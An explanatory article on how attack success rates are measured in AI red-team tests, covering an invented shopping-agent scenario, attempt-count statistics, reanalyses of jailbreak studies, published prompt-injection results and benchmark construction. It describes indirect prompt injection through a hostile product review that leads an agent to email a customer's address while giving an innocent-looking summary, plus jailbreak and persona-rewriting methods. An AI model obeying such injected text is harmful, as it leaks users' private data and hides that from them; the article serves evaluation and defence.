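# Measuring how often attacks on AI systems succeed in realistic red-team tests

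## How a red-team test produces an attack success rate

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and it was used in computer security long before it was applied to AI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". A red-team test uses inputs designed to make the system misbehave, whereas an ordinary evaluation checks whether it does its job on normal inputs.

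The target is the system under attack, either a bare language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or a whole application, which adds the operator's instructions, filters, stored data and tools. The attack goal is one specific violation the attacker wants to cause, and the payload is the adversarial text or other content the attacker submits to cause it. A judge then decides whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it in much the same way. This definition doesn't specify whether "attacks" means goals or single attempts, and the two can give very different percentages.

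Attacks differ in who carries them out. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attackers who can query a model from attackers who control a resource that the model will read. Query access allows a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse, and direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. An attacker who controls a resource can attempt indirect prompt injection by hiding instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output. The model then reads them while working for a user, who is often the victim.

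### One test from start to finish

Suppose an online shop gives its customers a shopping agent, a program in which a language model reads pages, calls tools and acts on the results. The agent can read product reviews, look up the customer's account and send email. One of the reviews contains an attack. This case and its numbers are invented, but *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar scenario inside real shop software.

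The evaluator begins with a rule that can be checked, such as "A customer's personal data may go to that customer and to nobody else." A rule like "The agent should be safe" is too vague to check. The evaluator then turns the rule into an attack goal, such as making the agent email the customer's home address to the attacker.

The evaluator then sets up the starting state by creating a fictitious customer with an address and a few past orders, listing a kettle for sale with a dozen reviews, and writing the customer's request, "Summarise the reviews of this kettle and list my recent orders." The request is proper, but it exposes the agent to the hostile review and the private data in the same session.

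Then the evaluator decides what the attacker may do. In this test the attacker is a third-party seller who can post one review through the shop's public form. The seller can't see the account, the agent's instructions or its replies. Each restriction affects the result. For example, a seller who could read the replies would be a stronger attacker.

The number of attempts is a separate choice, in this example ten. Each attempt consists of one posted review and one run of the agent, and the evaluator restores the shop to its starting state before each attempt. The ten reviews are written in advance. An adaptive attacker would rewrite the review after each failure, using whatever feedback the rules allow.

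Last, the evaluator decides what evidence counts. The agent's reply is unreliable, since it may say that the agent forwarded the customer's details when it sent nothing, or give an ordinary summary of kettle reviews after the agent has sent the address to a stranger. So the evaluator uses a state check, a judge that inspects what happened in the application. This one searches outgoing mail for the customer's address and looks at the recipient. Sending the address to the seller counts as a success for the attacker, while sending it to the customer does not. The check can still miss a real leak, for example if it searches for "12 Mill Road" and the agent writes "12 Mill Rd".

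Some runs don't show whether the attack works. For example, if the agent times out before it opens the reviews, it hasn't had a chance to resist the attack, so the evaluator should record the run separately.

Suppose the evaluator writes 20 attack goals, such as leaking the order history or issuing a refund, and allows ten attempts at each, for a total of 200 runs. Twelve runs succeed, achieving five of the 20 goals between them.

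| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-attempt rate: the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over goals | 12 of 200 attempts | 6% |
| Success within ten attempts: the share of goals with at least one success | 5 of 20 goals | 25% |

Both are attack success rates calculated from the same records. Readers can't interpret "25%" unless the report also says that each goal was attempted ten times. Smaller choices also change the rate. If one unsuccessful run per goal had timed out and the evaluator dropped those 20 runs, the single-attempt rate would be 12 out of 180, or 6.7%.

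Rerunning the whole test would probably give slightly different figures, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a rate describes only the session in which it was measured and may not reproduce. They suggest repeated runs to get an approximate value.

### From examples to percentages

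Early AI red teaming mostly produced examples. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues list discovering new risks as the first reason for doing so. For instance, red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found cases in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A developer can act on such a finding without knowing how often it occurs.

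Percentages are useful when a developer wants to run the same test on the next version. For the later image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that human testers had written and had GPT-4 produce more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that prepares requests for the image generator had refused or sufficiently rewritten prompts that broke the company's policy. OpenAI could repeat this test quickly and cheaply. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the wider shift from qualitative findings to rates, which researchers now routinely use to argue that one system is safer than another or one attack stronger, although such comparisons are valid only under certain conditions.

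Automated tests needed automatic judges to decide whether each attack succeeded. Early jailbreak tests often used a keyword rule that counted an attack as a success if the reply contained none of the stock refusals on a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This rule takes very little compute but makes obvious mistakes, since a model can avoid every phrase on the list and still write nothing of use to the attacker. Later tests used trained classifiers, such as the one released with HarmBench (a standard set of harmful requests from 2024), or general-purpose language models with grading instructions. All of these judges make mistakes, and the choice of judge can change the final rate.

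Attack methods changed over the same years. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes work from 2023 in which an algorithm with access to a model's internals searched for strings of characters that broke its refusals. In other methods, which didn't need that access, one language model attacked another and revised its prompt based on each reply. More recent attacks target agents through their tools and their trust in other agents.

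### Why agents made the setting matter

The harm that testers look for in a chatbot is usually in the text of its replies. If a model writes out instructions it should have withheld, the reply contains all the evidence a judge needs.

An agent's final reply isn't enough to show whether an attack succeeded. Suppose a hostile review tells a shopping agent to send an email. An agent that ignores the instruction normally doesn't refuse anything; it summarises the reviews, as the customer asked. An agent that follows the instruction may send the email and then write the same summary, so that the two runs differ only in the outgoing mail. A keyword rule that looks for refusals would mark both runs as successful attacks, and a language model that read only the summaries couldn't tell them apart.

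Whether an attack can work also depends on the application around the model. NIST traces many of these weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so text that an application supplies as data can act as a command. The application determines which text reaches the model, which tools the model can call, and whether a person has to approve an email before it goes out. A tester who pastes a hostile review into a bare chat window tests the model without any of this. The result could overstate or understate how well the attack works, because the real shop might block an email that the model tried to send, or might give the model abilities that the tester didn't think to include.

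### Four parts of a production-like test

Evaluators often call a test realistic or "production-like", meaning that it resembles the system in actual use. The description covers the application, the user's task, the attacker's access and the consequences, and a test can get some of these right and others wrong.

A realistic application is the software that customers use, with its permission checks and filters in place. Ahmad and colleagues compare several levels of access for testers, from an early model without safeguards to the released product. Only the released product fully represents the protections in force, including usage policy enforcement and abuse detection. However, users already have the product by the time testers report their findings.

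The task should be something a user would plausibly ask for. If the customer's request were "read this review and do what it says", we would learn little about the shop from a high success rate. Subject matter also counts. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a test of a banking chatbot needs prompts about banking, and that a rate from unrelated prompts can mislead.

Access means what a real attacker in that position could interact with, and how often. For example, a seller can post reviews but normally can't edit the agent's instructions. If the shop closes accounts after three suspicious reviews, the seller doesn't get ten attempts. Evaluators sometimes deliberately grant more access than this to learn how the target holds up in a bad case. This is reasonable, but the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary sellers would succeed.

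The agent's actions have to change something the evaluator can inspect. If the email tool only returns "sent", the evaluator can see that the agent called it but not whether a message would have got past the shop's own controls. A local mail server and a fictitious customer solve most of this problem without exposing anyone's data.

### What the open-source tools automate

Evaluators don't have to write every payload by hand. Four open-source tools that come up often in this field automate different amounts of the work.

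garak, which the chip company NVIDIA maintains, is a scanner. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts aimed at a particular weakness. Other components can encode, paraphrase or translate the prompts first, and "detectors" check the replies for the failure in question. By default garak collects five replies to each prompt and reports how many went wrong.

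Microsoft's PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is more of a toolkit for building tests. It runs single-message attacks and longer conversations that escalate step by step, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* site also offers standard test scenarios and a graphical interface for manual attacks. PyRIT's scoring components can use language models, a content-safety service or the tester's own code. Dheekonda and colleagues object that testers must already know which attacks suit which target and how to combine them. Their company, Dreadnode, makes a rival tool, though Dheekonda also helped write PyRIT.

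Promptfoo splits a red-team test into parts that are combined in a configuration file. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture* page, "plugins" generate adversarial content for a type of weakness, "strategies" determine how to deliver it, and a language model grades the target's responses. The tester also describes the application's purpose in writing, which makes the attacks more relevant to what the application does. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the company behind Promptfoo and would keep developing the open-source version.

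DeepTeam, from Confident AI, runs on the tester's own machine. According to Help Net Security's *DeepTeam* article, the tool uses language models to simulate the attacks and evaluate the results, and it offers filters to block the problems it finds.

Any of these tools could help with the shopping test, but the evaluator would still have to choose the rule, set up the shop, connect the tool to the review form and write the check on outgoing mail. The tools also count success differently. garak counts individual replies, which gives something close to a single-attempt rate. When Promptfoo refines an attack over several rounds, it stops at the first success or at the attempt limit, so counting its results by goal gives the rate of success within that limit. In the invented shop, the single-attempt rate was 6% and the rate within the attempt limit was 25%.

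## When two success rates can be compared

The 6% and the 25% in the invented shop come from the same 200 runs, so the difference between them clearly doesn't show that one shop is safer than another. In published work it is harder to spot that two rates measure different things, because they usually come from different experiments and both are called "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are unsound because the rates measure different things or don't measure what they are supposed to.

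### What a success rate estimates

Their argument starts from a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. These percentages accurately describe the people in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat them as estimates of survival in a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated an estimand. Calling the new treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to compare and that side effects or cost don't outweigh it.

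Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise without making the comparison useful. No competent medical researcher would compare treatments this way, but Chouldechova and colleagues found equivalent comparisons in well-cited red-teaming papers.

In red teaming, the estimand (the quantity being estimated) depends on a probabilistic threat model, which has three components. The success criteria state exactly which behaviour counts as a violation. The goal distribution is the population of attack goals that the tested goals represent. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. The estimand is the probability that an attacker under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that population. It also depends on how the evaluator combines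 several attempts at a goal into one result.

In the shop, the 20 goals stand for all the leaks and unauthorised actions that a hostile seller might want. Letting the seller read the agent's replies would change the estimand, even with the same agent. It is also easy to overlook which model the attack was developed on. If researchers tune an attack on model A and test it on both A and B, a lower rate on B doesn't show that B is more robust, because they didn't tune an attack on B.

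Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing rates. The estimands must be comparable, meaning that a difference between them would support the claim. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its estimand. Even a carefully standardised test can fail this second condition, for example if some of the "harmful" prompts are harmless, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

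### From one attempt to many

The number of attempts is the commonest source of trouble, and the arithmetic is short. Take one goal, and suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that it reaches 98% in 392 attempts. The reported success rate can therefore rise from 1% to 98% with no change to the attack or the target.

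A real test has many goals, and p differs between them. The single-attempt rate is the average of p over the goals. Success within k attempts, which some papers write as ASR@k, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. The first average doesn't determine the second. If every goal has p = 0.1, the single-attempt rate is 10% and success within ten attempts is 65%. If instead attacks always succeed on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, both rates are 10%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

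For a given average single-attempt success rate, the success rate within k attempts is highest when every goal has the same chance of success, because retries add nothing for goals that always or never succeed. Putting the average rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore gives an upper limit, as long as the attempts on each goal are independent and equally likely to succeed. An adaptive attacker, who learns from failed attempts, could exceed that limit.

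How successes are spread across goals can matter more in practice than the average success rate. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Google's Gemma-2-9B model behind different defences, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. One defence, which has the model assess the request itself before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts. Another, which screens requests with a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Single attempts therefore succeeded about twenty times as often against the classifier as against the self-check. But within 100 attempts the attacker achieved 12 goals against the self-check and 10 against the classifier. The classifier's 440 failures (4.4% of 10,000 attempts) were concentrated in those ten goals, an average of 44 per goal.

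An evaluator who has stored the results of many attempts can calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts without estimating p. If c of M stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the probability that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zhang and colleagues calculate this for every goal and take the average. With ten stored attempts, three of them successful, a random five include a success with probability 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed 0.3 into the earlier formula gives 83%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, since the formula is curved and errors in the estimated p don't cancel.

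Both formulas need distinct attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that in part of their own experiment, a hundred attempts amounted to one attempt repeated, because the attack text never changed and the model was set to pick its most likely words. They turned up the randomness and reran everything. To check for this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each goal by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main corrected experiments. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a fault, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal every time.

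### Two published comparisons, reanalysed

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their jailbreak method, generation exploitation, and 0.31 for an established rival called GCG. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The researchers drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model then chose the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The researchers ran it for 500 steps, then generated a single reply using the last string.

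The 0.89 is therefore close to a rate of success within 392 attempts, and the 0.31 is a single-attempt rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the figures can't show which method is more effective. They suggest a fairer test would try 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced while it ran.

They also reran the generation-exploitation experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, with the original 100 requests and 49 replies under every setting. The single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings, which partly contradicts the original claim that certain settings make the models more vulnerable. But the rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for at least one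 success in 49 attempts.

Their other reanalysis is of a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024), who compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but tried the baseline, the unmodified requests, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

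The 0.83 doesn't generalise, though. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) act on the criticism by giving every attack in a category the same number of queries, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each. They treat plain requests the same way. On Llama 2, plain requests achieved 4% of goals within five queries, 9% within 36, and still 9% within 80. Luo and Han used a temperature of 1, a different judge and different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues had themselves objected that many of Chu's requests weren't harmful. The lower temperature and the more clearly harmful requests probably explain most of the gap, but neither paper separates their effects.

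There is still a good case for a fair baseline. Luo and Han tested three well-known role-play templates on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with five queries per goal. The templates achieved 0% or 1% of goals, while asking directly achieved 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Developers seldom publish success rates at several attempt counts for the same test, but Anthropic did so in a chart for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, since superseded. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* used the chart to argue that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model. Willison (2025) transcribed the values in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table compares them with the values the formula gives if every goal has the same chance of success and attempts are independent.

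| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10 attempts, equal chances | 100 attempts | 100 attempts, equal chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

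Every measured rate is below its ceiling, so the chance of success must vary between goals, or the attempts aren't independent. The Opus 4.5 figures fit a simple pattern, though other patterns would fit them too. If these attacks never succeeded on 37% of the goals and had a 7.5% chance per attempt on the other 63%, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Fitting the same kind of split to Gemini 3 Pro gives 71% at ten attempts, well above the measured 60.7%, so dividing goals into breakable and unbreakable isn't enough to explain its rates.

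The gap between models also depends on the number of attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 at one attempt and 1.5 times at a hundred.

Press reports disagreed about which test produced the three Opus 4.5 figures. VentureBeat attributed them to coding environments attacked by Shade, an adaptive tool made by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributed them to a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

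Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the model, shows that VentureBeat's version is wrong. It reports the Shade coding results at 1 and 200 attempts, not at 10 or 100. The success rates are also far lower, at 0.7% and 17.5%, or 0.3% and 10.0% when the model reasons at length before answering. The test with 1, 10 and 100 attempts is Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. VentureBeat's article later attributes the 4.7% to that benchmark, which contradicts its earlier account.

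The card has two charts for this benchmark, one for indirect prompt injection alone and one that adds direct prompt injection and jailbreaks. The 63.0% almost certainly comes from the combined chart. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an attack success rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 on the indirect part. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors by then, but the corrections are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The indirect figure matters most to someone whose assistant reads email from strangers, because much of the 63.0% reflects users attacking the system themselves.

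Gray Swan collected the attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked well on several models, so the rates describe strong attacks replayed against Opus 4.5. A typical attacker might succeed less often, and one who adapted to this particular model might succeed more often. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, but that result cannot simply be added to the series because it comes from another Gray Swan test.

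Shade's coding results offer a second check on the formula. A single-attempt success rate of 0.7% implies a ceiling of about 75% within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 17.5%. Because Shade adapts, it could in principle have exceeded that ceiling. The large shortfall suggests that Opus 4.5's weaknesses in coding were confined to a minority of goals.

### How precise a rate is

A success rate from a small test could easily have come out differently. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. The usual 95% interval is calculated with a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

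The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate r measured on n independent cases is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). For the five goals out of 20 in the invented shop, this gives 6% to 44%. It works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%, and with no successes it has zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate under which the observed result wouldn't be surprising. It gives 11% to 47% for the shop. The "exact" or Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly and is more cautious, at 9% to 49%.

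Published tests can be just as small. In Anthropic's computer-use tests with Shade, all the success rates within 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests the tests had 14 goals. Opus 4.5's rate of 28.6% without extended reasoning would then be four goals out of 14, with a Wilson interval of 12% to 55%.

When a test records zero successes, the same reasoning applies in a one-sided form. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this "rule of three", zero successes on 300 independent prompts are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

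With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 had no failures in the computer-use test, even within 200 attempts. If there were 14 goals, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 19% (the rule of three, which is less accurate for small n, gives 21%). Anthropic reports that the rate for the same model in the same mode rose to 78.6% after Gray Swan supplied a stronger version of the attacker. The 19% limit accounted only for chance in which goals the test included, not for a stronger attacker.

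Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replies to critics of red-team statistics, including Chouldechova and colleagues. Kaur accepts their criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues don't draw that conclusion either, and object only to invalid comparisons. Kaur asks how far a clean result, meaning one with no harmful replies, should shift the odds between one rate of harmful replies and a rate half as high. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't shift the odds by a factor of two.

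Kaur adds that when the higher rate is 1%, seeing no failures in 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the lower rate than seeing one failure, by a factor of 1.4. Even one failure favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

The reply helps in deciding how large a test must be before a clean result means much. It doesn't make figures like 0.89 and 0.31 comparable, because they estimate different things. It also assumes that the trials are roughly independent. The figure of 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used prompt set in which later researchers found duplicates, as Luo and Han note.

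Repeated runs of one scenario violate the independence assumption more seriously. The shop test has 200 runs but only 20 goals, and the ten runs at each goal share the same wording, starting state and weaknesses. Suppose the 12 successes fell on five goals as 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Treating all 200 runs as independent gives an interval of roughly 3% to 9% around the single-attempt rate of 6%. Calculating a rate for each goal and basing the interval on how much those 20 rates vary gives roughly 0% to 12%. The 200 runs therefore estimate the success rate about as precisely as 65 independent runs would. Adding new goals would improve that precision much more than adding runs of the same goals, which would help only a little.

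A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in a success rate without a special formula. The evaluator draws goals at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many goals as the test, then recalculates the rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. Zhang and colleagues also resample the attempts within each goal. One of their headline results, 67 goals achieved out of 100, has an interval of 51 to 70.

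Large attempt counts can give a false impression of precision. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser, new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, and each bar in its chart is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. But the attacker had 100 attempts per web environment, so the attempts may come from only a few dozen environments, and the confidence interval should reflect that smaller number. The denominator is also unusual because it includes only attacks that the model encountered, so an attempt doesn't count as a failed attack if the model never opens the hostile page.

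### Other ways to measure an attack

A success rate gives little information about how much work the attack took or how much damage it could do. Evaluators have several other measures, but each leaves something unmeasured.

| Measure | What it tells the reader | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success within k attempts | How many goals a persistent attacker achieves | How quickly each one fell |
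| Queries to first success | How long a successful attack usually takes | Goals that the attacker never achieved |
| Cost | What the attacker must spend in money, computing or labour | Often, the work done before the first query |
| Transfer | Whether an attack developed on one target works on others | How an attacker would do with access to the real target |
| Severity | How harmful the successful results are | How often success occurs |
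| Discrimination | How well an attack separates safe from unsafe systems | How many goals an attacker would achieve |

Attacks with similar success rates can need very different numbers of queries. Zhang and colleagues ran two attacks on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B and achieved 95% and 89% of goals within 100 attempts. Across their three main targets, the median number of queries to the first success was under two for one attack and between 11 and 25 for the other. They estimate this number as (M + 1)/(c + 1) for a goal with c successes in M stored attempts, and they exclude goals with no successes. An attack that achieved only one goal in a hundred, but did so on its first query, would therefore score very well, so this measure should be reported with a success rate.

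A conversation is a more natural unit of measurement when the attackers are human. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports roughly one policy violation per 25 chats on Gray Swan's public red-teaming platform.

Query counts measure only part of the effort an attack takes. Luo and Han limit the number of queries to the target because queries cost money and risk detection. But some of their attacks, such as GCG, first require heavy computation on a separate model whose internals the attacker can see, and the query limit doesn't cover that computation.

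Whether an attack transfers to other models matters most when the attacker can't practise on the real target. Zou puts the share of attacks that transfer at 15% to 50%. A transfer rate is only meaningful for a stated pair of models, since an attack may transfer easily between two similar systems and fail on a third.

Accounting for severity can change a result more than any choice of interval. Zhang and colleagues graded the successful replies behind their 67 achieved goals and found that only 24 goals had a reply with specifics that someone could act on.

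Kaur proposes replacing the success rate with discrimination when a test is meant to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failure is then good evidence that the system is safe. Now suppose the attack still succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems, but also against 85% of safe ones. Five failures in a row would then be weaker evidence of safety than the single failure in the first case. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. Measuring them for a real attack would require systems already known to be safe or unsafe, which evaluators rarely have.

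## Fixed sets of adversarial prompts

Many red-team tests take their attack goals from a ready-made list, send every target the same prompts and report the share that succeed. The list represents what Chouldechova and colleagues call the goal distribution. A badly chosen list can make the result meaningless even when everyone counts attempts the same way.

### How a prompt set is made

The makers of a set start with categories of harm, such as violent crime or privacy violations, and write or collect base requests for each. A base request is an attack goal in plain words, with nothing added to get it past the model's defences. The makers then turn each base request into payloads by applying attack methods, such as wrapping it in a role-play or encoding it. A hundred base requests and ten methods give a thousand payloads. After removing duplicates and broken payloads, the makers freeze the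 set and test every target on it.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, shows how many decisions go into building a fixed prompt set. Maple, Yucel and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety test. They dropped one of its 12 harm categories, specialised advice, because the rules there only require the model to add a disclaimer, which an attacker can ignore. They ran the prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two, which showed that a harmful answer was possible. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had replied safely, because a jailbreak can only be tested on a prompt that a model otherwise answers safely. Two reviewers picked 24 prompts from the top 75 in each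 category, preferring short, clear ones, which gave 264 base requests.

The attack methods came from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Most methods have adjustable settings, so the team tested different settings on about 15 other requests and kept those that worked best against three models. The benchmark has 12 methods, but the results cover only 11 because the automatic judge couldn't handle the other one.

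The filter favours requests that most models handle safely, so the results don't estimate how models respond to harmful requests in general. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three models used for tuning, was also a target in the later test. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap after running the test and warn that the result may overstate this model's vulnerability.

Removing duplicates matters because near-copies let one weakness count many times. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured duplication in AdvBench, a prompt set from 2023. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of its prompts had a near-copy. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the next 23, so AdvBench provides much less information than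 the same number of distinct prompts would.

### Where the prompts come from

Some prompt sets are based on companies' usage policies. For *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) merged the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of forbidden use. They chose ten questions for each category, some from older sets and some generated by a language model, and two people checked every question. The study later appeared under the name JailbreakRadar.

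This approach makes coverage easy to state, since anyone can see which categories have questions, but it does less to make the prompts realistic. A policy lists what a company forbids, which may have little to do with what people ask for or how they phrase it. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench keep repeating phrases such as "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions", though few people with something to hide would describe their plans so openly.

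Other makers collect attacks from people trying to break a system. The security company Lakera built its b3 benchmark from a game in which players attacked ten invented applications, including a travel planner that they tried to trick into inserting phishing links. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports 194,331 different attacks from the game, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful ones on seven models and kept the best seven for each application at each of three defence levels, or 210 in all.

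Players adapted their wording to each application, which makes these attacks more realistic than a list of forbidden questions. But the attacks cover only the applications the game's designers chose. Players also saw a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt, and a real attacker would rarely get such precise feedback.

Language models can produce many more prompts, usually by rewriting a set of base requests in different styles. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added a persona, a short description of the person supposedly asking. They used up to 150 HarmBench requests and six targets. RainbowPlus, an existing rewriting tool, succeeded in 15.3% of attacks without personas, 25.7% with a "historical revisionist" persona, and 13.3% with a yoga instructor persona.

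A single persona tends to make the prompts resemble one another. When a model instead invented a suitable expert for each request, the success rate was 22.3% and the prompts shared fewer words than those from RainbowPlus alone. Using invented ordinary users as personas produced the most varied wording but hardly raised the success rate, which was 16.0%.

Varied wording doesn't necessarily widen coverage, since all these prompts derive from the same HarmBench requests. Rewriting can also change the request. In one successful attack, a "stay-at-home mom" asks how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. The reply could be an ordinary political argument, so someone has to check generated prompts before they go into a fixed set. Deng and colleagues warn that the personas can be stereotypical and capture little of real people's experience. Language is a further limit. Alotaibi,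 Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, tested models in English and Arabic and had trouble fully automating the generation of effective prompts across languages.

Human testers can supply some of what the personas lack. Deng and colleagues gave 11 industry practitioners a version of the tool in which they wrote the personas themselves. Each of them found some of the resulting prompts surprising. Participants who wrote about themselves were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than those who wrote about a fictional character, so this choice can affect which harms a test covers.

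### From HarmBench to the sets of 2026

HarmBench set the pattern for later benchmarks. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. They judged all replies with the same classifier. They also fixed the length of the replies, because they had found that measured success rates fell as replies got longer. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite HarmBench, AdvBench or one of four sets derived from them. Researchers still use HarmBench as raw material, as Deng and colleagues did.

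The MLCommons benchmark also tests each model on the same requests without the attacks. The increase in the rate of unsafe replies under attack is called the resilience gap. Across eight models, the rate rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked.

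A negative gap can mean that the model detected the jailbreak and refused, that it failed to interpret an encoded request, or that the judge failed to interpret the reply. Maple and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and the results by type of attack fit more than one. Role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and small changes to the text did so only 12% to 15% of the time.

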